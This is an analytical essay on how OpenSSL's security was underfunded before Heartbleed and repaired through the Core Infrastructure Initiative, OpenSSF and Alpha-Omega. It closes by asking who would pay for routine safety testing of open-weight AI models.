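# Lessons from funding open-source software security after Heartbleed for open AI models

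## Heartbleed and the unpaid review of OpenSSL before 2014

Heartbleed was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between computers on the internet. Its disclosure on 7 April 2014 forced emergency repairs at Google, Yahoo and many other large websites. It also drew attention to how little funding OpenSSL had. OpenSSL is open-source, so anyone may read, use, change and pass on its source code, and by 2014 banks, phone makers and governments had relied on it for years. Its maintainers (the people who review changes, fix flaws and issue releases) were a handful of programmers, mostly volunteers, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks the Linux Foundation, with money from technology companies, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund neglected projects of this kind. Other funds followed, some of them public. AI developers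 now publish models that anyone can download and run. These models also need checking, and it is unclear who will pay for it.

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the server encrypt what they send each other under the rules of Transport Layer Security (TLS). Code that follows those rules correctly is hard to write, so most developers never write it and take a ready-made library instead. The first version of OpenSSL came out in December 1998, as a continuation of an older project, SSLeay, according to Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*. By 2014 two-thirds of web servers used it, as Eghbal (2016) reports in *Roads and Bridges*, a study of the labour behind free code, and it was the default cryptographic library on Android phones as well. It was also big. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) gave its length as 429,699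 lines. (Walden, who counts statements and not lines, arrives at about 100,000 for the version in which the flaw first appeared.)

### How the flaw worked

The faulty code was part of the heartbeat extension, a small addition to TLS that lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) describes the message format: one byte for the type of message, two bytes for the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

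Suppose an honest browser sends 20 bytes of content and puts 20 in the length field. The server reads that number, copies 20 bytes from memory, starting where the content begins, and sends them back. Now suppose an attacker sends one byte of content but puts 65,535 in the length field, the largest number that two bytes can hold. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the length of what had arrived, so it copied the one byte and the server memory next to it, up to about 64 KB in all, and sent everything to the attacker, who could then repeat the request. In the advisory published with the fix, OpenSSL (2014) attributed the flaw to "a missing bounds check" and added that a malicious server could read a client's memory in the same way.

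The contents of those 64 KB were a matter of luck. They could be useless, or they could include passwords or the site's private key, the secret number a server uses to prove its identity. Anyone with that key can pose as the site and, under some conditions, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, challenged the public to steal the key from a test server, and two people did so within about a day. One researcher needed 2.5 million requests to extract a key and another only 100,000, according to Communications of the ACM. The fix was a small check that compares the two lengths and discards the request if the stated one is too large.

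Robin Seggelmann, a co-author of the heartbeat specification, wrote the code. Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's most active developer, reviewed it and added it to the project on New Year's Eve 2011, at about eleven at night according to Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet*. The code reached users with version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the flaw independently on 2 April. The OpenSSL team, now aware of both discoveries, released the fix and went public on 7 April.

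The number of sites the flaw exposed is hard to establish because operators of the most popular ones fixed it before anyone could scan them systematically. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that it affected between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular. The upper figure comes from a scan two days after disclosure, in which 60 per cent of encrypted sites supported heartbeats and 91 per cent of those ran web-server programs known to be vulnerable (0.60 × 0.91 is about 0.55). The lower figure comes from older data on two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL began to support in the same release that introduced heartbeats. In that data, 32.6 per cent of sites supported one of those versions, and 72.7 per cent of these ran vulnerable server programs, which gives 23.7 per cent. Codenomicon had guessed 66 per cent, which was the combined market share of the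 web-server programs Apache and Nginx. That figure is probably too high, since some operators of those programs still ran older versions of OpenSSL that did not have the flaw.

At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable to Heartbleed. It is less clear whether criminals or spies had used the flaw before April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks from before the disclosure in traffic recorded at four sites, but that is a small sample of the internet. Attempts to exploit the flaw began within 24 hours of the announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

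### What OpenSSL lived on

Most of what the public knows about OpenSSL's finances comes from Steve Marquess, a consultant to the US Department of Defense who had set up the OpenSSL Software Foundation to raise money for the developers. In April 2014, while Heartbleed was in the news, he published an essay online about the foundation's income. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation earned the rest from support contracts and consulting, and its gross revenue had not passed $1 million in any of the previous five years.

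At the consulting rate of $250 an hour, a year's donations would have bought eight hours of a developer's time. The foundation was also short of people able to do the work. Marquess counted about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on, because the few people who knew the code well enough were busy with day jobs, families and OpenSSL itself. Those contracts represented 400 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. More donations could not have quickly fixed the shortage of people.

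The contracts did not pay for review either. Some were annual support agreements. Others paid for new features, for adapting the library to one customer's unusual systems, or for validation under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic software. Almost every contract specified a deliverable, and none of that money covered managing releases, reviewing code or cleaning up old code. Marquess was scathing about the validation work in particular. He thought it contorted the code to meet arbitrary requirements, did nothing for its overall quality and took scarce people away from improving it.

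Eghbal writes that much of the foundation's revenue went on security-related testing, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This was most likely the government validation, which Marquess described as having large outside costs, rather than a security audit, a time-limited expert review of the code that ends in a list of findings. In the article that Portside carries, Marquess said OpenSSL had never had a security audit. He blamed the contracts, which required specific deliverables and left the team no room for audits and reviews, "the unsexy activities that lead to a quality code base".

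Sources disagree about whether OpenSSL had even one full-time developer. Marquess wrote that it had one, Henson. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) likewise has a single full-time employee, along with 11 developers who gave much of their time. Walden writes that there were none, and The Register describes a core team of four volunteers. In a CNN story that McNeil (2014) forwarded to a security mailing list, *Your Internet security relies on a few volunteers*, Marquess puts the whole team's labour at perhaps two full-time workers. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what "full-time" means. Henson had no other job, but he lived largely on contract work, so he could be full-time on OpenSSL without anyone paying him full-time to maintain it. (Before the foundation existed he had earned less than a fifth of what Marquess did, which shocked Marquess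 into creating it.)

Whichever count is right, maintenance clearly suffered. Walden found that at the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL had nearly 1,500 unresolved issues, no release plan, and no policy for handling vulnerabilities, and the team was still supporting a version from 2005.

The publicity brought in about two hundred donations in one week, most of them for $5 or $10. They totaled roughly $9,000, enough for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate. Marquess was grateful but said bluntly that this was no way to pay for such a library. He wanted the companies and governments that used OpenSSL to fund at least half a dozen full-time developers, free of contract work.

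### The "many eyes" claim

Before Heartbleed, people often said that open-source software is secure because anyone can inspect it. The classic statement is by Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how volunteers built the Linux operating system. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, and he named the rule Linus's Law after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds. His more careful version says that, given a large enough base of testers and co-developers, someone will pin down almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to somebody. The reasoning is that people bring different tools and habits to a program and can search it at the same time with little coordination, so each extra person makes it more likely that somebody is suited to a given bug. Raymond also recorded Torvalds's reservation that the person who finds a problem is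 often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

Heartbleed looks like a clear counterexample. The faulty lines had been public for more than two years, and Marquess listed those who had missed the bug. The programmer who wrote them had a proven record and had helped write the specification. The OpenSSL team had reviewed his code, and the wider OpenSSL community had access to it. Multinational companies and government agencies with huge resources used OpenSSL and did not report the bug. Security researchers had studied OpenSSL closely enough to publish papers about it, and any of them would have been proud to find this bug. Marquess was not puzzled that "a few overworked volunteers" had missed it. He wondered why such things did not happen more often.

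That list has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The first is that hardly anyone had really read those lines. The Register thought it possible that only Seggelmann and Henson had studied them before other developers adopted the release. Marquess defended the adage to Communications of the ACM but stressed the word "enough", because visible code does not help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Raymond's condition was about co-developers, and OpenSSL had very few of them despite its millions of users. If so, paying more people to read the code would have helped.

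The other possibility is that people, including Henson, did review the code but missed the flaw. Two days after the disclosure, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) that reviewers need automated analysis tools and security training as well as a careful reading of the code. He added that most programmers, however brilliant, have never had that training. But Walden points to work by Kupsch and Miller on how much trouble security tools had with flaws of this type. Walden also cites David Wheeler's list of methods that could have worked, including simpler code and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input) with checks on memory use. On this account, paying for more ordinary code review might have achieved very little.

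Both views are probably partly right. But two groups independently found the flaw within twelve days of each other in the spring of 2014, which suggests that skilled people with enough time could readily find it. In both cases, the finders were security professionals working for companies. Raymond responded to Heartbleed by calling for "a dedicated civil-engineering brigade" to hunt for such flaws before they did damage, which is very different from trusting that enough interested users will turn up.

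### Free riding

None of the companies that used OpenSSL had paid for an audit, though they had much at stake. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told MIT Technology Review that the reason was what economists call free riding, in which people benefit from a shared good without paying towards it.

Suppose that 1,000 firms use a library, that each expects to lose $10,000 from an undiscovered flaw in it, and that an audit that would find the flaw costs $500,000. The audit is worth $10 million to the firms together, twenty times its price, but only $10,000 to any one of them. A firm that bought it alone would end up $490,000 worse off, so no firm does. If they split the bill evenly, each would pay only $500, but an even split doesn't happen by itself. A firm that expects the other 999 to pay can keep its $500 and get the same protection, and every firm can reason this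 way. A real audit might miss the flaw, but even one with a 5 per cent chance of finding it would be worth $500,000 to the group.

An audit is all or nothing, but firms can usually choose how much effort to put in. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, analyzes that case. It assumes that the probability *P* that the system works rises with everyone's total effort, but by less and less. A firm with $10,000 at stake will keep spending until another dollar adds only 1/10,000 to *P*, while the thousand firms as a group should continue until another dollar adds only 1/10,000,000. If more firms adopt the library, the group should spend more in total because more firms gain from each improvement, but the point at which each firm stops spending doesn't change. So on Varian's assumptions, a shared library gets no more scrutiny as it spreads, even though it becomes more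 valuable.

The shortfall depends on those assumptions. One is that efforts add up, as they roughly do when people review the same code. Where reliability instead depends on the least careful participant, and all participants are alike, Varian finds no shortfall. When efforts add up but the firms differ, the firm with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work and the rest free-ride. Google's discovery of Heartbleed fits this last result fairly well, since Google had enormous exposure and already employed skilled security staff.

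Free riding cannot be the whole explanation. In the example, a firm that expected to lose more than $500,000 would buy the audit even if nobody else contributed, and some of OpenSSL's users were surely large enough. Durumeric and colleagues report Cloudflare's estimate that cancelling its customers' security certificates after Heartbleed would use about $400,000 of extra bandwidth a month, which was only one of the costs to one company. A firm deciding in 2012 would have had to discount such a loss by its probability, which nobody knew. Part of the problem was that the large users did not know there was anything to pay for. Marquess admitted to Eghbal that he, like everyone else, had once assumed the OpenSSL team was large and well resourced. Marc Maiffret, of the security firm BeyondTrust, complained that people imagine some "magical effort" keeps open-source code safe. Wysopal thought the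 key problem was that nobody could gauge which pieces of internet infrastructure mattered most. Collecting money would not solve this, because somebody also has to find out which projects are going unchecked.

### Open-weight models and the question of who checks them

An AI model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term. People often call such models "open source", but most come without their training data or training code, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves "open-weight" for models released this way. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek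 V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

Routine scrutiny of such a model would mean checks repeated on a schedule or at each release, rather than a single study or a response to a crisis. Testers would run the model on many inputs and score what it does (behavioural evaluation), and they would try to get past its safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help. They would then have to repeat the tests on altered copies, because anyone can change a downloaded model by training it further (fine-tuning). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a worst-case assessment has to cover what the model does after malicious fine-tuning. Someone would also have to examine the training data where the developer has published it, track the modified versions that other people share, and triage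 reports from users, deciding which problems are real, how serious they are and who should deal with them. Much of this work lacks settled methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to the monitoring of models already in circulation, and finds little research on safety tools made for open weights. Individual tests do happen. Besides the DeepSeek study, CAISI has measured how far Kimi K3, another open-weight model, can get in developing attacks on software. But testing one release does not commit anyone to test the next, or to retest the same model when someone discovers a new way round its safeguards.

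The free-riding argument also applies to shared goods other than code. A careful test of a popular open-weight model would be useful to everyone who builds on the model, but most of them would have little reason to pay for it alone. Since 2014, companies and governments have tried several ways of paying for the security of shared software: pooled funds, in which one body spends several donors' money on projects it selects; grants from a single company or state; and salaries for engineers who work inside open-source communities. Which of these, if any, could pay for routine scrutiny of open-weight models, given that nobody can read weights line by line like code?

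## The Core Infrastructure Initiative and the repair of OpenSSL, 2014 to 2020

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit consortium of companies that, among other things, pays Linus Torvalds to work on Linux. On 24 April 2014, seventeen days after the Heartbleed disclosure, it announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII). Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, had asked technology companies for $100,000 a year each for three years, and he told eWEEK that every company he called "just wanted to help". Digital Trends' *Facebook, Microsoft, Google, and peers pledge support for OpenSSL* names thirteen of them, whose contributions would total $3.9 million over the three years. Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce joined in May, and Kerner (2014), in *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, reports the new total. Eighteen companies would take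 three years to contribute that amount, so much of the money reported as "raised" must still have been promised rather than paid. The total came to $1.8 million a year, to be shared among all the neglected projects the initiative might want to help.

The CII eased the free-riding problem by pooling money, since a company that paid $100,000 a year could see $1.7 million of other companies' money going to the same purpose. But firms outside the fund could still get the same repairs for free. Each contributor got good publicity and some influence, through a seat on the steering committee that decided where the money went.

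An advisory board of seven told the committee which projects most needed help. Its members included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Linux developer Ted Ts'o and the cryptographer Matthew Green (Linux Foundation, 2014). Ts'o worked for Google, one of the funders, and Green had co-founded the group that the CII paid to audit OpenSSL. Still, it helped to route the money through a foundation. According to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, some developers who would have refused money directly from a business would accept it from the CII.

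### The first grants

The money could pay for full-time fellowships for developers, security audits, test equipment, travel and meetings, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014). In May the steering committee picked its first three projects: OpenSSL; OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines; and the Network Time Protocol project, whose software keeps computers' clocks synchronized. The CII paid two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years. It also funded the Open Crypto Audit Project, a non-profit research group, to audit OpenSSL.

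The CII also supported the OpenSSL team's first face-to-face meeting, in late 2014, which was probably one of the initiative's smallest expenses. Walden reports that the members used the meeting to draft the project's first release strategy, coding style guide and security policy.

After that, projects applied. They had to explain how the money would improve security and what milestones they expected to reach, and the CII and its advisers voted, sometimes with conditions attached. The committee met every quarter. In June 2015, as the Linux Foundation (2015) announced, it renewed annual grants for OpenSSL, OpenSSH, the time-protocol software and GnuPG, an encryption program. It also gave $452,000 to three efforts that could serve many projects at once:

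- $200,000 went to two developers of Debian, a version of Linux, for "reproducible builds", which let anyone confirm that a finished program really came from its published source code.
- $192,000 went towards a bug-finding tool designed to raise no false alarms, with OpenSSL as its first test.
- $60,000 went to Hanno Böck, a researcher who had already found several OpenSSL bugs by fuzzing.

The worst result came from the time-protocol grants. Some developers had broken away to start a rival version, NTPsec, and the CII funded both projects. Linux Magazine judged that this did little to relieve the shortage of money and staff and left two rival projects where there had been one. The CII renewed neither grant for 2017.

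Nicko van Someren, speaking for the CII, told the magazine that it did pay for maintenance but would rather pay for work with lasting value than for "preserving the status quo". The CII could renew a grant only while the team was making progress and the project remained a priority. These rules are sensible for a small fund but awkward for routine scrutiny, because that work never finishes and, when it goes well, leaves little progress to report.

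### What the audit found

The CII announced the audit in May 2014, but the auditors, from the security firm NCC Group (2015), did not introduce the project until the following March. Tom Ritter, an NCC Group consultant, said in *OpenSSL To Undergo Major Audit* (Peters, 2015) that nobody could do the job well on nights and weekends. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the OpenSSL team was rewriting much of the library for version 1.1.0 and wanted the auditors to review the new code.

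*The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit* (White 2016) puts the size of that code at between 412,000 and 494,000 lines. Kenneth White, who presented the results for the Open Crypto Audit Project, warned that they could not get schedule, funding and quality all at once ("Pick 2"), so the auditors ranked the parts of the code by priority. In the first phase they concentrated on the cryptographic routines and on the code that reads certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. They reduced about 20 million certificates to 277 that exercised different paths through the code, then fuzzed one certificate-reading function for 228 hours and 28.6 million runs without a crash. The second phase covered the TLS code, where Heartbleed had been. There the auditors found two flaws that might have let an attacker run code on another machine and two that could have taken a service offline.

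OpenSSL (2016) reported that the audit had found no defect of moderate or higher severity in any released version. That result understates the audit's value, because the auditors were mostly reading unreleased code, and any flaw they caught there never reached users. One problem received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It was in DTLS, a variant of TLS for traffic such as video calls. White's slides put DTLS among the lower priorities, so the auditors might have skipped it if their budget had been tighter.

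The auditors also made five broader recommendations, and by December 2016 the OpenSSL team had acted on most of them. It had replaced the hand-written code that assembled outgoing messages with safer building blocks, split up most of the overlong functions the auditors had named, and made fuzzing part of normal development. It had not yet cleared all the warnings from Microsoft's compiler. This was months of work for people who knew the code, and in 2013 the team did not have enough people even for the contracts it had already signed.

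Two more audits followed. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, arranged the first, which covered the new version of TLS and the random-number generator. The auditors' report, published in 2019, described two flaws, which the team fixed before release. OpenSSL (2024) announced the results of an audit of the main cryptographic component, with 24 findings, none serious enough for a CVE. Three audits in about ten years is far better than none, but it is not routine scrutiny. The recurring checks were automated scans of the code and a rule that a core team member had to approve every change from July 2014, and two people from 2017.

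### Walden's before-and-after study

In a 2020 paper, Walden tried to measure in detail how OpenSSL changed. He used a program to measure the size and complexity of the code at the start of each month, and counted the commits (recorded changes) and their authors. He also went through the project's list of vulnerabilities and interviewed one developer, Rich Salz, who had joined soon after Heartbleed.

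His method, regression discontinuity, fits a straight line to the monthly figures before a cutoff date and another to the figures after it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The assumption is that, without the intervention, the first line would simply have carried on. The model is

*y* = *α* + *τD* + *β*₁(*t* − *c*) + *β*₂*D*(*t* − *c*) + *ε*

where *y* is the measurement in month *t* and *c* is the cutoff month. *D* is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from the cutoff onwards, so it works as a switch. With the switch off, the equation is a line that reaches height *α* at the cutoff and has slope *β*₁. With it on, the line jumps by *τ* and its slope changes by *β*₂. The last term, *ε*, is whatever the line fails to explain in a given month.

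Walden set the cutoff for the code measurements at February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed, and used 25 months on each side. He used April 2014 and 50 months on each side for commits and authors, which changed immediately but varied a lot from month to month.

| Measurement | Level before cutoff | Jump at cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of code | 113,341 | −12,260 |
| Deepest nesting (conditions inside conditions) | 13 | −6 |
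| Average cyclomatic complexity (paths through the code) | 8.49 | −0.62 |
| Style inconsistency score | 57.0 | −53.0 |
| Commits per month | 46.2 | +122.4 |
| Authors per month | 7.1 | +13.7 |

Commits to OpenSSL rose from about 46 a month to about 169, which Walden rounds to a tripling. The increase has a standard error of 31, so its size is uncertain, but commits clearly rose. The number of contributors also grew, from 51 in all the years before Heartbleed to 554 in the years after, although 331 of those 554 made only one commit.

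The improvements mostly lasted. At the end of 2019, complexity was still falling and the style score was 7.1, down from 58.9 in the month of Heartbleed. The code started growing again in 2016 as the team added features.

The vulnerability counts are the most interesting part. People reported 66 vulnerabilities in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Reports averaged 4 a year before 2014, jumped to about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, then dropped to about 7. The team fixed 91 in those three busy years. (The 91 covers whole calendar years, so it seems to include Heartbleed itself and two flaws reported earlier in 2014.)

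Only five of the 91 flaws were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were in older code, some of it years old, and had gone unreported while the project's record looked good. The count alone would have made OpenSSL look safe in 2010 and dangerous in 2015, because a count of known flaws depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are. OpenSSL averaged 7.0 reports a year in the four years before Heartbleed, when few people were checking the code, and 7.3 a year from 2017 to 2019, when the project had compulsory review, regular scans and constant fuzzing. The later flaws were also milder, with an average severity of 4.2 on a ten-point scale, down from about 5.5.

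Walden concludes that a low count of reported vulnerabilities may mean only that a project puts little effort into finding them. He does not discuss AI, but the same reasoning should apply to an open-weight model with few reported failures. Readers can learn very little from a short list of problems unless they know who tested the model and how hard they looked.

### How much of the repair the money explains

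It would be easy to read Walden's figures as the return on the CII's investment. They can't quite bear that.

One problem is how Walden chose the cutoff. He picked February 2015 by eye because the plots of nesting and style visibly drop there. He then looked for an explanation and found a good one, which is that the team reformatted the entire code base that month to match its new style guide. But choosing a date because the data jump there almost guarantees a large estimated jump, and the standard errors don't account for the search. The drop in style inconsistency mainly reflects the reformatting. The same clean-up reduced the deepest nesting from 13 levels to 7.

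The slopes are better evidence. Average complexity had been rising very slightly before the cutoff, and afterwards it fell by about 0.04 a month. Over 25 months that adds up to nearly 1.0, more than the initial drop of 0.62, and leaves the average about 19 per cent below where it started. One burst of reformatting would not produce a steady two-year decline, so people must have kept working on the code.

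The CII was not the only new source of money for OpenSSL's developers. In May 2014 Smartisan, a Chinese phone maker, gave OpenSSL one million renminbi, about $160,000, and in December it gave the same amount again. In *Another record-breaking donation from Smartisan Technology*, which announced the second gift, Marquess (2014) credited the first gift and other donations with paying for Matt Caswell to work full-time. He expected the second gift to pay for two more developers. Walden counts only two developers paid by donations in all, so one of these positions may have started later or fallen through. Either way, donations paid for at least as many full-time people as the CII did. Caswell, who was paid from donations, announced the reformatting that Walden uses as his cutoff.

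OpenSSL began to receive more attention at the same time as more money. Within months, Google and the OpenBSD project each started their own version, BoringSSL and LibreSSL respectively, so two more groups were going through the same code and competing for OpenSSL's users. Researchers who had never looked at OpenSSL now had a reason to. The sixteen vulnerability reports that identify how the flaw was found all list fuzzing, and nine of them credit OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google runs.

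Walden also studied only OpenSSL. He had no similar library that suffered the same embarrassment but got no money, and he says his results may not generalize. He planned to compare OpenSSL with two other libraries, BoringSSL and GnuTLS, which would help somewhat.

The study establishes that a badly neglected project recovered within about two years and stayed recovered for at least three more. The recovery probably required full-time staff, and the CII paid for two of them. What those people did makes this inference reasonable, but the regression does not test it.

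### The badge and the census

The CII could not pay for developers on every project, so it also built two cheaper tools. One was a best-practices badge, which Wheeler, its technical lead, describes in *Core Infrastructure Initiative best-practices badge* (2016). To earn it, a project had to meet 66 criteria, such as publishing a way to report vulnerabilities and running automated tests. Projects certified themselves, as SecurityWeek reported, and the badge brought no money. By early 2017, more than 600 projects had signed up and more than 60 had earned the badge.

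Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL would have met 62 per cent of the criteria for the Core Infrastructure Initiative's best practices badge. It earned the badge in February 2016. Walden suggests that the badge may be a better sign of security than a count of vulnerabilities, and it does at least record a project's practices rather than the flaws outsiders happen to have found. But the badge's designers already knew how OpenSSL had failed, so their criteria were likely to flag the OpenSSL of 2014. That result is therefore weak evidence that the criteria would flag the next project with serious security problems.

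The other tool was a census, meant to find neglected projects before they caused a crisis. David Wheeler and Samir Khakimov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, built it with money from the CII and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to the Linux Foundation. They took software packages from Debian and scored each for risk, using factors such as its number of contributors, popularity, number of CVEs and exposure to the network. *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026) describes the result as a list of 428 projects scored from 1 to 13. The score was meant only to show which projects people should look at more closely. *Open Sourcing the Census Project* reports that it was very good at finding software that was still popular but hardly maintained.

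A fund that waits for applications will miss projects that have nobody to write one. The CII's census also treated inactivity as a possible sign of risk, although an inactive project can look finished and safe from outside. Emily Ratliff, who ran the CII, told Threatpost that it was looking for critical projects that had matured and were no longer seeing active development.

The online summary of Wheeler and Khakimov's *Census I Whitepaper* (2015) notes that xz-utils, a set of compression tools, was among the "riskiest" projects in the CII's census. In 2024 it emerged that someone who had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust had planted a backdoor in xz-utils. The census had flagged the project nearly nine years earlier, but that was not enough to prevent the attack. One correct warning in a list of hundreds does not show that the census's scores predict trouble well.

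### The end of the initiative and OpenSSL's income since

The first pledges ran for three years, to 2017. Around then van Someren called the CII "resource constrained", with more work than money. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation launched the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which absorbed the CII and two similar efforts, one started by GitHub's security team and the other by Google and others. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) explains that progress would be easier if the three merged. The badge also moved to the OpenSSF. OpenSSF explained that grants had largely funded the CII, whereas membership dues would support the new body, with extra contributions for particular projects. Because dues recur every year, the new body would not depend on another crisis like Heartbleed to bring donors back.

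OpenSSL had not expected the CII's money to last. In a 2023 blog post, the project said it was grateful for the funding but called it "a short-term interim measure". It had since tried several replacements. Contracts for specific features helped but did not bring in reliable income. Sponsorship covered equipment but was too small and unstable to fund hiring. From 2020 onwards, the project succeeded by selling support. By 2023 it had just over 70 support contracts, which paid for eight people to work full-time on engineering, management and administration.

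Contracts keep the project going, as they did in 2013, when they left no time for review. Some customers still want a government FIPS certificate, which they can now put under their own brand. Others pay for technical help or for fixes to old versions that the project no longer supports for the public. The difference from 2013 seems to be scale and how the work is organised. Seventy customers paying for similar services can support a permanent staff, who also develop the library that everyone else gets free. This gets round free riding by selling something that non-payers don't receive. It works only if customers want what is sold, and a company can want a certificate without caring whether anyone reviews the code.

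The business has kept growing. OpenSSL's commercial arm, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026), reported that all its revenue in 2025 came from support contracts and that it finished the year close to break-even after nearly doubling its staff to 21. Customers renewed 86 per cent of their contracts, though the announcement gives no dollar totals. A separate non-profit, the OpenSSL Foundation (2024), still takes sponsorship, and its largest named backer is Bloomberg. The foundation said these gifts had helped it hire more staff too.

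These salaries pay for a lot of code review. In OpenSSL's statistics for 2025, people working for the project made about half of the commits but did 72 per cent of the reviews. Individuals without a company affiliation made 21 per cent of the commits and did only 2 per cent of the reviews. Outsiders are evidently much more willing to write code than to review other people's. Support contracts did not cover everything, so Alpha-Omega, a fund within the CII's successor, paid for the 2024 audit.

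## OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, 2020 to 2025

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which absorbed the CII in 2020, gets most of its funding from membership dues. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 117 premier, general and associate members. General members share three of the 20 seats on the governing board, and associate members share one. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies hold most of the rest.

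OpenSSF spends little of its members' dues on grants. Its technical council gave $100,000 to five proposals in 2024 and $663,248 to 14 in 2025, all for OpenSSF's own technical initiatives. Most of what the foundation produces is for everyone: free courses with nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025, security checklists, and tools such as Sigstore, which lets developers sign a release so that users can check where it came from. OpenSSF has also automated the CII's census idea, and a program now estimates the importance of 500,000 projects every month. The working group in charge of it has four to six regular contributors. Some of the council's grants paid for security audits of OpenSSF's own tools. OpenSSF has relied mainly on Alpha-Omega to pay for audits and engineers at other projects. Since 2023, Alpha-Omega has been a directed fund, which is a separate pot of money with its own donors and decision-makers.

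### Log4j and the $150 million plan

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. From 2013 it treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer, and it could run whatever code came back. An attacker only had to get that text logged, for instance by typing it into a username box. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021. Log4j belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a respected non-profit with a security team, but volunteers maintained the library and the foundation had not provided any paid reviewers for it.

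This time governments took part in the response. The White House called technology companies and open-source foundations to a meeting in January 2022. That May, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published the Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan, which proposed ten programmes costing about $150 million over two years. One programme would have had outside reviewers check the code of up to 200 critical components every year, far more than the CII ever did.

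Six companies (Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware) pledged a little over $30 million at the launch. It is unclear how much of the other $120 million ever arrived. By March 2026, when seven companies promised another $12.5 million for open-source security, Alpha-Omega had given out just over $20 million in four years, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That is about a seventh of what the plan was meant to spend in two years. The comparison is rough because some money went to other programmes, but the plan probably fell well short of its target.

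### Large grants to a few projects

Alpha-Omega started in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. Google added a further $1 million, bringing the first year's total to $6 million, and Amazon agreed to add $2.5 million. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft and Michael Winser of Google led the fund. *2022 Annual Report* (Scovetta and Winser, 2022) describes its two halves. Alpha would make large grants to a few central projects, and Omega would use automated tools and a few experts to search the 10,000 most important projects for serious flaws.

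Alpha made six grants in 2022, totaling $2,060,000. The Eclipse Foundation, which looks after more than 400 projects, received two of them, worth $550,000 together. The Rust Foundation ($460,000) and the Python Software Foundation ($400,000), which each support a programming language, received one each. The other two went to jQuery ($350,000), a library used on about three-quarters of popular websites, and Node.js ($300,000), which runs JavaScript on servers.

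Scovetta and Winser looked for critical projects that were "shovel-ready", where money would bring quick results. They did not try to rank projects, because they thought it pointless to ask whether Node.js mattered more than Python when both plainly deserved consideration. In practice, their approach favoured organisations that already knew security experts and could hire and manage them, which kept Alpha-Omega's own staff small. A project run by one tired volunteer can be just as critical but is almost never shovel-ready, and Scovetta and Winser admitted that they had no proven way to fund security work on projects with a single maintainer.

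They also promised not to fund any project that one of their donors governed. This ruled out Google's TensorFlow, Amazon's FreeRTOS, and npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which Microsoft owns through GitHub. The rule stops companies from using a pooled fund to pay for their own products, but each new donor can shrink the list of projects the fund may help.

Alpha-Omega's spending has grown every year, though it has not always counted the money in the same way.

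| Year | Grants | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | $2,060,000 | Money granted that year |
| 2023 | 10 | $2,841,968 | Money granted that year |
| 2024 | 20 | $4,548,900 | Money that recipients used that year |
| 2025 | not stated | over $7 million | Money paid out that year |

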